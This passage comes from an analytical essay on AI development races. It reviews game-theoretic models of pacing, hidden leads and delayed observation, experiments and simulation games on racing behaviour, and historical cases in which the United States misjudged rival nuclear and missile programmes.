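Between the two cutoffs, both firms would earn more if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down alone loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but that is enough to make it race. A firm in this position can be right about its rival's capability and still cause a race by misjudging its rival's intentions. Once it speeds up, the rival has a reason to speed up too, which makes the original misjudgment look correct.

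Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. If the frontier is only slightly above the threshold, level firms that follow the pacing strategy pause until safety catches up. If it is far above, they race, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and would remain in danger throughout the wait. Firms that wait too long to make an agreement may therefore be unable to keep it.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.25 to 0.1 and the other from 0.5 to 0.2. The firms' spending doesn't affect g, so the only safety resource they control is delay.

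### How a hidden lead builds up

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms keep their newest work private. A model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after an observation delay L. Suppose two firms have been pacing and one of them secretly starts to race.

For the next L units of time, the rival sees only models that the cheating firm developed before it sped up. The cheating firm advances at speed 1 and the rival at speed g, so by the end of the delay the cheating firm has a hidden lead of L(1 − g). When the first sign of extra progress appears, the rival starts racing too, but it can't go faster than speed 1, so it never closes the gap. Its faster work also takes another L to reach the market, and until then the cheating firm's new products compete with products developed at the old pace.

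What may deter the cheating firm is the endless, dangerous race that follows. With a constant hazard, its expected profits simplify to:

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/(r − α + β + λ), where a = r − α + βg + λ

The cheater's payoff is what it earns while its rival's products still advance slowly plus what it earns in the open race. A longer delay, L, raises this total. At intermediate risk, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than L*, the delay at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. If risk is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay. If risk is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any delay.

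The following example, which is not from the paper, applies these formulas to invented values. With α = 1, β = 0.5, g = 0.5 and r = 0.6, pacing is worth 1/0.35, or about 2.86. At λ = 0.3, a is 0.15 and cheating is worth 6.67 − 4.17e^(−0.15L), which reaches 2.86 when L is about 0.60. At λ = 0.4, cheating is worth 4 − 2e^(−0.25L), which reaches 2.86 when L is about 2.24.

| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing with no head start | Longest delay at which pacing survives (L*) | Hidden lead at that delay |
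|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 2.22 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 3.86 | 1.93 |
| 0.50 or more | 1.67 or less | Any | No limit |

Greater danger makes a longer delay tolerable because a firm profits from its hidden lead only until disaster strikes. With a delay of one time unit, cheating is worth 3.08 at λ = 0.3, more than the 2.86 from pacing. At λ = 0.4, the same head start is worth only 2.44. To make up for the extra danger, the firm needs a larger lead, which takes longer to build in secret.

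Firms must therefore roughly agree about the danger as well as see each other's progress. If the delay is one time unit, a firm that believes λ is 0.4 will keep to the slow pace, but one that believes it is 0.3 will break away. For an agreement to hold, the delay must be short enough that even the firm that takes the risk least seriously keeps to the slow pace.

These time units have no fixed length. If one unit is a year, the tolerable delay at λ = 0.3 is about seven months, but the firms are then very impatient, discounting profits at 60% a year. If they discount profits at 10% a year instead, one unit is six years and the tolerable delay is more than three and a half years. The example therefore can't show whether four months, the time Anthropic kept a finished model private, is short enough.

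A short delay does not guarantee restraint either. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, because a firm that slows down while an equally advanced rival races loses ground without making anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. This would help only if the rival learned the evaluators' findings soon enough to respond.

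### When a rival may never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, which came out two months earlier, each firm chooses only when to stop. It advances at full speed until then and can't start again afterward. The risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can go only so far. To find the limit, the two economists imagine a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. This firm expects to pull ahead, so it overestimates what it would gain by continuing. The limit is the point at which the danger would make even this firm stop. A real firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and find it best to stop too.

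Delays in learning what a rival has done can remove this limit. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and remains exposed to a disaster its rival may cause. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there may be others in which both stop. If the delay is short, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they may go somewhat past the limit, but the expected excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

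In one numerical example, the critical average delay is 15 time units, even though a race lasts only one time unit on average before a disaster. At that delay, if a firm stops, its rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before a disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because a safe future is worth about 8.5 times as much as an endless race.

As in the later paper, greater danger makes delays easier to tolerate, but only if the risk stops when the research does. If existing systems stay dangerous after both firms stop, greater danger can prolong the race, because firms that face a high risk whatever they do have less future profit to protect and so care less about adding to the risk. In that case, a danger that is severe but no longer growing can't stop the race.

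*Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility that a firm is a "crazy" type that never stops racing, and only the firm itself knows whether it is crazy or rational. The following thresholds come from the paper's formulas, using its example values and an average delay of two time units. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is an endless race, even when both firms are rational. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, a firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever if it expects that even a rational rival will keep racing until it sees the firm stop. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever, which is at most 4.4% when each thinks its rival is 50% likely to be rational.

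These firms need very little trust because the danger in the example is so great. Two careful developers could still end up racing because each thinks the other is reckless.

Faster news can make matters worse. At a trust level of about 8%, rational firms in the example can agree to stop on the same date if news takes more than 2.3 time units on average. Between 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is an endless race, because each firm does better to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Below 0.56, a firm that stops first gets a reply quickly enough to make the risk worthwhile. Faster news has this harmful effect only when trust is between about 7% and 12%, so it is a weak argument against transparency in general. But two very suspicious governments might want to commit to a stopping date before improving their monitoring, or move straight to very fast monitoring.

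### Warnings that a rival has reason to doubt

The firms in both papers know how dangerous the technology is. A real developer may be the first to discover a danger and then have to convince a competitor that it isn't exaggerating the danger to gain time. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two labs in this position. Each lab has a private system for detecting danger and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

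The labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Because they fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. Sharing evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a lab that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in its evidence. Warnings are most credible when the recipient is close to being able to verify them itself.

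Suppose a leading lab finds a dangerous ability in its model in January and warns its rival, which won't have a model that can reproduce the finding until June. If the rival believed the warning, both labs could finish a four-month safety project by May. If the rival waits until June to check, the project ends in October, and for several months both labs have models with the dangerous ability. A large lead gives a developer more time for safety work, but it may also leave the rival less able to judge whether that work is necessary. Letting the rival, or an evaluator it trusts, test the leader's model in January would reduce the delay.

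*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) doubts that even a believable warning would change much. It models a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces developers that a full one would be worse than they thought. Because the winner takes nearly everything in this model, the pressure to deploy first hardly changes, and the race may even accelerate, depending on how developers compare themselves with their rivals. A warning shot helps if it leads governments to impose liability or companies to share the winner's profits. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about danger largely because both firms in their model keep earning money while they pace. The effect of a warning may therefore depend more on how much the runner-up stands to lose than on how well developers measure risk.

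### Can one company's promise slow the others?

A firm that expects its rivals to race may join them even when it thinks everyone would be better off if nobody raced. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are enough firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though the expected value of reaching it is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

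According to the same article, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. The commitment has to change what competitors expect, which a safety budget they can't see or a delay the company could quietly reverse won't do. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its six-week delay, so the delay gave a sceptical rival little reason to revise its estimate of Anthropic's speed.

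The size of the response is less certain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs passing through a dangerous period of rapid progress. The period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common limit on the computing power each may use for capability research. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under the common limit. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works and may not reinforce restraint at all. The 18 months is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the calculation shows how the forces interact rather than how long real labs would take.

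In the same scenario, racing leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. Requiring every lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% lowers this to 54%, while the common rule lowers it to 4%. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that safety researchers keep learning over time, even with little computing power. If that assumption is wrong, delay helps less than the scenario suggests.

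Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if each published its discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. Showing rivals how fast a lab is moving isn't enough in this model, because each lab chooses a fixed share of computing power for research and can't retaliate later. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can retaliate, so prompt information about rivals' progress helps them even if they share none of their methods.

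### Biased observers and a third competitor

None of these models includes a competitor that consistently misjudges its rivals' progress. *Racing to Ruin* comes closest with its always-optimistic firm, but that firm doesn't take part in the race and only helps to locate its limit. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have old but accurate information, and they know how old it is.

Adding measurement errors to that model, an extension that is also new here, suggests that overestimates and underestimates have different effects. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for intermediate risk, a firm paces until it sees anything inconsistent with its rival pacing, and then races forever. If a faulty test puts the rival's model above the safety threshold, the firm starts to race. The rival sees this after the usual delay and races too, so even one brief overestimate ends an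 agreement that neither firm wanted to break.

Firms that knew their tests were imperfect would presumably ignore small discrepancies, which would give a cheating firm more time before its rival responds. A cheating firm gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time, so if the rival ignores any difference smaller than d, its response comes d/(1 − g) later. In the earlier example with λ = 0.3, a margin of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the delay, so the longest observation delay at which pacing survives falls from 0.60 to 0.40. A margin of 0.3 adds 0.6, so pacing fails even if each firm shows its models to the other immediately. The effect is the same if the rival consistently underestimates the cheating firm by these amounts, provided that the cheating firm knows about the bias and decides to exploit it. More accurate tests and earlier disclosure can therefore partly substitute for each other.

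The results about observation delays and distrust cover only pairs of rivals, but some of these papers also consider larger groups. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms shifts an industry's resources from safety to speed, and the limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms that immediately see each other stop. Restraint is probably harder to maintain in larger groups when it requires everyone's cooperation. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of being willing to stop, two rivals are both willing 81% of the time, and five are all willing only 59% of the time. Two American companies could also see each other's progress promptly and still race, because neither can see what a third developer in China has built.

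## Experiments and simulation games

The firms in game models calculate every payoff exactly, but people often don't. To see how people react to a rival, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had them race each other for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The data supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses, which were that players would be more careful when unsafe moves carried a risk of up to 90% rather than 60%, and that a player's general willingness to take risks would predict unsafe moves. The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analyses that they chose after collecting the data.

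### A race with safe and unsafe moves

The researchers recruited players online and matched them in pairs. Each player acted as a company racing for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

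Unsafe moves also earned more points right away. If both players made a safe move, each earned 1 point, and if both made an unsafe move, each earned 2. If only one made an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who won the 60% version after making unsafe moves half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

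The table shows how many points a player could expect from three simple ways of playing and how often players made unsafe moves from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Actual share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, constant unsafe play was a very poor strategy, yet players made unsafe moves as often as when the maximum was 60%. An occasional unsafe move could still make sense, because in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback.

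The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how players behaved in the other two. A simple comparison suggests that players were less careful when the risk was low, though the difference is barely statistically significant. (One figure caption gives the opposite result, but the averages and test results agree.) However, 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

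### How players reacted to a rival

The exploratory analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players and used regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor is associated with a choice while holding the others fixed. In the most detailed regression, the odds that a player who had just played safe would make an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had made one. For a player with an otherwise even chance of making an unsafe move, that means a chance of about 65%.

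Some of this apparent reaction may come from differences between pairs, since two reckless players will often make unsafe moves one after the other even if neither is reacting. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the factor falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

The effect of position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The next table shows how each additional step of lead changes the odds of an unsafe move, calculated from the coefficients of the most detailed regression.

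| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in odds per step of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

The paper's title, which suggests that players who are behind are more likely to make unsafe moves, is too strong a summary of the data. Players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move when both players had just played safe, but this effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After an unsafe move of their own, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. The difference between these two patterns is significant (p = 0.011). In simpler regressions that give position the same effect whatever the last moves were, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make unsafe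 moves, but not significantly so.

Position was also hard to separate from past behaviour. An unsafe move advances a player half a step further than a safe one, so the gap between two players is half the difference in their numbers of unsafe moves. A player who was one step ahead had made two more unsafe moves than the rival, and players who had fallen behind had been more careful so far. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and don't isolate the causal effect of one round's moves on the next.

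The study also includes a model in which players copy successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy is to start with a safe move and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who always makes unsafe moves, this keeps a player half a step behind, where no setback can happen. The model fits the data best when its players copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random, so it is compatible with the observed behaviour but does little to explain it.

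A setback in this game harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who fear losing would also endanger their rival or the public, which is the main concern about frontier AI.

### How to test a misjudged position

The experiment's main limitation for studying the effects of misjudging a rival is that players didn't have to estimate anything. After every round, they saw their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and exact progress. The results show how people respond to a rival's true position, but testing how they respond to a mistaken belief about it would require another treatment.

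In an experiment on estimation errors, researchers could give each player a random head start or handicap, so that position did not depend on how careful the players had been. Players would not see the rival's moves or earnings, only an estimate of its progress. At random, the estimate would be correct, one step too high or one step too low. Players would know it could be off by a step, but not in which direction. Comparing players who had the same true gap but saw different estimates would isolate the effect of the error.

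Studying bias is harder, because experimental economists generally avoid lying to participants. They could instead show each player only the rival's fastest rounds, and tell players they are doing so. A player who didn't allow for this would overestimate the rival, much as a reader of flattering benchmark results might. The researchers could also pay players for guessing the gap correctly, to check that the display had misled them. If a setback cost both players their earnings, the game would be closer to an AI race in which a disaster harms everyone.

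Detecting a small effect from the treatment would require many more players. Suppose that wrongly believing they are a step further ahead cuts players' odds of making an unsafe move by a quarter, lowering a 50% chance to about 43%. Researchers would need roughly 760 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Decisions by the same player are not independent, so the number required would be higher.

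### Contests in which rivals can or can't see each other

Other experiments have varied what competitors know about each other, but they measure effort or risk-taking and are unrelated to AI safety. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) studies a contest in which players can pay in each round for a random draw, which represents an attempt at an innovation. The player with the highest draw at the end wins a prize. Players see only their own best draw in one version, while in the other a leaderboard also shows the best draw so far by any player.

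The leaderboard encourages followers when the leader's score is low and discourages them when it is high. The players behaved largely as the theory predicted. Followers were more likely than leaders to pay for another draw, and both became less willing to do so as the leading score rose. In theory, a leaderboard can reduce the number of draws and the quality of the winning one in a short contest, because followers have little time to catch up, but it improves the winning draw if the contest is long enough.

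A calculation from the paper's formulas suggests that overestimating the leader could end this contest early. In the two-player version, a draw averages 8 points and costs about a tenth of the prize. If the leader has 10 points in the last round, one more draw gives the follower a 29% chance of winning, which is well worth the cost. A follower who wrongly believed that the leader had 20 points would put the chance at 8% and give up.

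Hudja and colleagues also describe several earlier experiments. In one by Deck and Kimbrough (2017), players didn't know whether the innovation they were looking for was possible. Hiding rivals' results led to more success, because players who learned that nobody had succeeded yet doubted that anyone could. Ludwig and Lünser (2012) found that feedback between the two stages of a contest changed how players divided their effort between the stages but not their total effort.

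Evidence from larger online contests is more favourable to leaderboards. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) combined data from prediction contests with experimental competitions among students. Hudja and colleagues report that it found a public leaderboard increased both the number of entries and the quality of the winning entry. Longer contests may explain part of the difference, as the theory suggests, but the two studies also differ in their tasks and participants.

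Patent races, in which firms build up knowledge until one reaches a target, have produced a different pattern. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave players complete information and varied their starting positions. Tied players invested most, leaders somewhat less and followers least. A follower in a patent race has to make up the whole gap, so it has more reason to give up than a follower in the leaderboard contest, who could take the lead with one lucky draw. The leader in that contest also had less to gain from another draw. AI development is closer to a patent race when progress depends on accumulated data, chips and expertise, and closer to the leaderboard contest when a single discovery or a stolen model can let a follower catch up.

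If those patterns carry over, a follower in a patent race that overestimates its rival should invest less, while a leader that does so may think the race is tied and invest more. None of these experiments tested this, because any information players saw about their rivals was accurate. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, notes that firms often research in secret, so it is questionable to assume, as patent-race theory commonly does, that they know each other's positions.

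It is also unclear how a change in effort would affect safety. A developer that stops trying to lead could move its engineers to safety work, or it could cut its safety team along with everything else. Experiments on risk-taking are slightly more relevant. In earlier tournaments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. However, those risks were ordinary gambles, and the players had no safety precautions they could abandon.

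### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games give players much more realistic choices than laboratory races do, including secret research, treaties and espionage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, and compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

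Each turn represents two years. All teams commit to their actions at the same time and can keep research and policy actions secret. A team can judge how close its rivals are only from what they publish, what they say in negotiations and what it can steal.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies. Five larger games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance. Players were mainly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America.

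Deception was common. A company might sign a treaty restricting dangerous research and then continue the research in secret. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. Teams also stole one another's models and research secrets. Players who had neglected security were often surprised near the end of the game when a rival caught up. They lost their lead because they had underestimated the rival's access to their work.

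Accurate information could be dangerous too. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked when it learned, through public research or spies, that its rival was about to complete the most advanced AI. A false report that a rival was nearly finished could presumably provoke the same response.

Players acting as companies talked to governments a great deal about safety but often put it off until the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to delay, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. In some games, players paused development earlier, which often led to better outcomes.

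These patterns suggest hypotheses, but they do not measure how likely real companies are to behave this way. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and wrote rules that let companies get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. A roll of the dice often decided whether the final AI was safe. Players also knew that the game was about to end, and a team that delays on the last turn may lose, whereas a real company can release its model a few months later.

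The evidence also depends heavily on three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and then wrote about what they saw. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and add that the facilitators regularly compared notes, so their impressions were not independent.

The players' beliefs about the countries they represented also affected the results. They generally portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race. But judging by the description of the groups, few of the players had any experience of Chinese policymaking, so their choices are better evidence of what Europeans and North Americans believe about China than of what China would do.

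The games also have no comparison group that would show the effect of misjudging a rival. Facilitators could create one by running the same scenario many times and randomly assigning each group an intelligence briefing with an accurate, overstated or understated estimate of the rival's capabilities. They could then record how much research capacity each team moved into or out of safety work. Each game would provide only one result for the whole group, so even a series as long as the existing one could detect only large effects.

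## Nuclear, missile and biological weapons cases

Germany's defeat and the opening of American archives have let historians find out what rivals really had in several weapons races of the 1940s to 1960s. American officials overestimated some rival programmes by a factor of more than 30 and underestimated others by years. The effects of these errors on safety are harder to establish, partly because historians cannot observe what would have happened with different estimates, and partly because safety in these races could mean careful handling of a dangerous technology or a lower risk of war.

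### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd urged President Franklin Roosevelt to support atomic research because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Roosevelt approved an American programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, whose annual cost peaked at 0.4% of the country's output.

Houghton (2013) reports in *The Principal Uncertainty* that in 1942 American scientists estimated the German lead at six months to two years. They knew little about German work on a bomb, so they inferred the lead from what they knew about the country: its scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, its industry was strong, and nobody doubted that Hitler would want the weapon. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping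 atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due.

That same month, the German leadership decided against trying to build a bomb. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) gives three reasons. The work would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not guarantee that a nuclear reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Americans had good reason to respect German physicists, but they were wrong about what the German government would ask those physicists to do.

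Evidence of the mistake arrived slowly. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British atomic scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but seem not to have tried hard to alert their American colleagues. British intelligence reached the same conclusion by the end of the year and told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and its intelligence work, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not rule it out while reports that Germany had enough raw material remained unexplained.

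Groves had also sent a team of soldiers and scientists, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found German papers that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later calling the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" of this.

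Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, recalls in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that he left before Christmas. He had doubted the threat earlier, but in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling colleagues why. The project continued without him. Its purpose had already begun to shift from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, so a correct estimate of the German threat no longer determined what the project did.

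The early link between the estimate and the decision is better documented. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Einstein said in 1947 he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scientists' fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This claim is much harder to support, because the war with Japan or the later rivalry with the Soviet Union could have provided other reasons to build them.

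There is less evidence that the overestimate reduced technical safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues say he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests, and they attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany. But Teller's colleagues did calculations that made the danger look improbable, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. Fear of a German bomb could explain haste in 1942, but not the decision to go ahead with that test. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that safety funding fell relative to spending on performance, but they give no figures.

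### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that Soviet factories were mass-producing ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975) say in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact in papers they wrote that year.

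American intelligence agencies combined their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, and an agency that disagreed could add its own view. The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers the agencies expected. It draws on Parkinson and Potter, the CIA memo *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and documents the State Department has published.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
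|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | Not given here |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
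| Later count | | 4 | 91 |

When the agencies made the first of these forecasts, they had identified no ICBM launch sites apart from the test range. They based the low end on the output of one missile factory and the high end on the output of two. They also had a count of Soviet test flights. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. Analysts still assumed that large-scale deployment would follow, because tests of the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, continued.

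Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6 missiles and wait for a smaller one. American analysts could observe the missile tests but not this decision, just as Compton could judge the quality of German physics but not how Hitler's government had chosen to use it.

By September 1961, photographs and other intelligence had identified Soviet launch sites and ruled out many suspected ones. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) therefore estimated 10 to 25 launchers. The range allowed for sites the Americans might have missed, since they had good coverage of only just over half of the most likely areas. Belfield dates the discovery that there were only four missiles to June 1961, but the estimate issued that month was still 50 to 100.

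The services explained their disagreement in footnotes to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the August 1960 estimate. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it. His Army counterpart argued that the failure to find evidence of deployment was important evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army's approach worked better, but its forecast of 50 launchers for mid-1961 was 12 times too high.

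Each service also had a financial interest in the estimates. A high estimate of Soviet forces strengthened the case for the Air Force's own bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, so they had reason to prefer low estimates. Their estimates were closer to the truth, but that doesn't show that they were more impartial.

Belfield argues that fear of a missile gap brought the American build-up of ICBMs forward by around five years. The dates in his essay suggest a smaller effect. The United States first tried to test an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union's successful test, so the fear cannot have started the American programme, though it may have enlarged or accelerated it. The build-up also continued after the fear proved mistaken. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 missiles when it discovered its mistake in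 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

Belfield's claim about safety is about the risk of war, not missile accidents. On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, signalled in a speech that the United States knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated him and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Belfield also describes the largest nuclear test in history, nine days after the speech, as part of the immediate response, though the Soviet Union could hardly have prepared such a large bomb in that time. If he is right about the humiliation, a correct estimate also increased the danger because of how the Americans announced it.

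### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces an American forecast that mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. The CIA repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949. Five days later, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, ten months before the earliest date in the forecast.

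Analysts had warned readers that their evidence was weak. In an early estimate quoted in a CIA study of the failure, they called any attempt to estimate Soviet production capacity over the next ten years "at best educated guesswork". Some of what they did know was misleading. For example, they had learned that Soviet leaders were seriously disturbed by the project's lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

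Houghton blames the poor American forecasts of the Soviet bomb more on prejudice and poor organisation than on Soviet secrecy. After the war, the government scattered Groves's centralised intelligence team across several agencies. Many American scientists regarded Soviet science as backward, and Groves thought Soviet industry would need 20 years to make a bomb. Others reasoned that if a totalitarian system had failed in Germany, it would fail in the Soviet Union too. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, adds that the responsible CIA office was so occupied with general Soviet intentions that it neglected nuclear questions. Forecasters also did not account for how much the Soviet Union was learning from its spies in the Manhattan Project. Belfield thinks it could not have caught up in four years without them.

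The clearest effect of the underestimate was that officials were slow to rebuild the intelligence organisation that could have corrected it, because they thought they had years to spare. The CIA set up a scientific intelligence office only in January 1949, seven months before the Soviet test.

It is unclear whether underestimating Soviet nuclear progress made anyone safer. The United States felt little pressure from a Soviet bomb for four years and could have used that time to seek international control of nuclear weapons. Belfield says that early proposals failed because the American government lacked interest and Stalin distrusted them. After the Soviet test, the American government overruled J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists and decided to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Physicists had discussed such a bomb since the war, so the surprise was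 probably not the only cause of the decision.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and that President Dwight Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The underestimate only delayed the American rush, because Eisenhower sped up the programme after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded the following month.

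### The Soviet biological weapons programme

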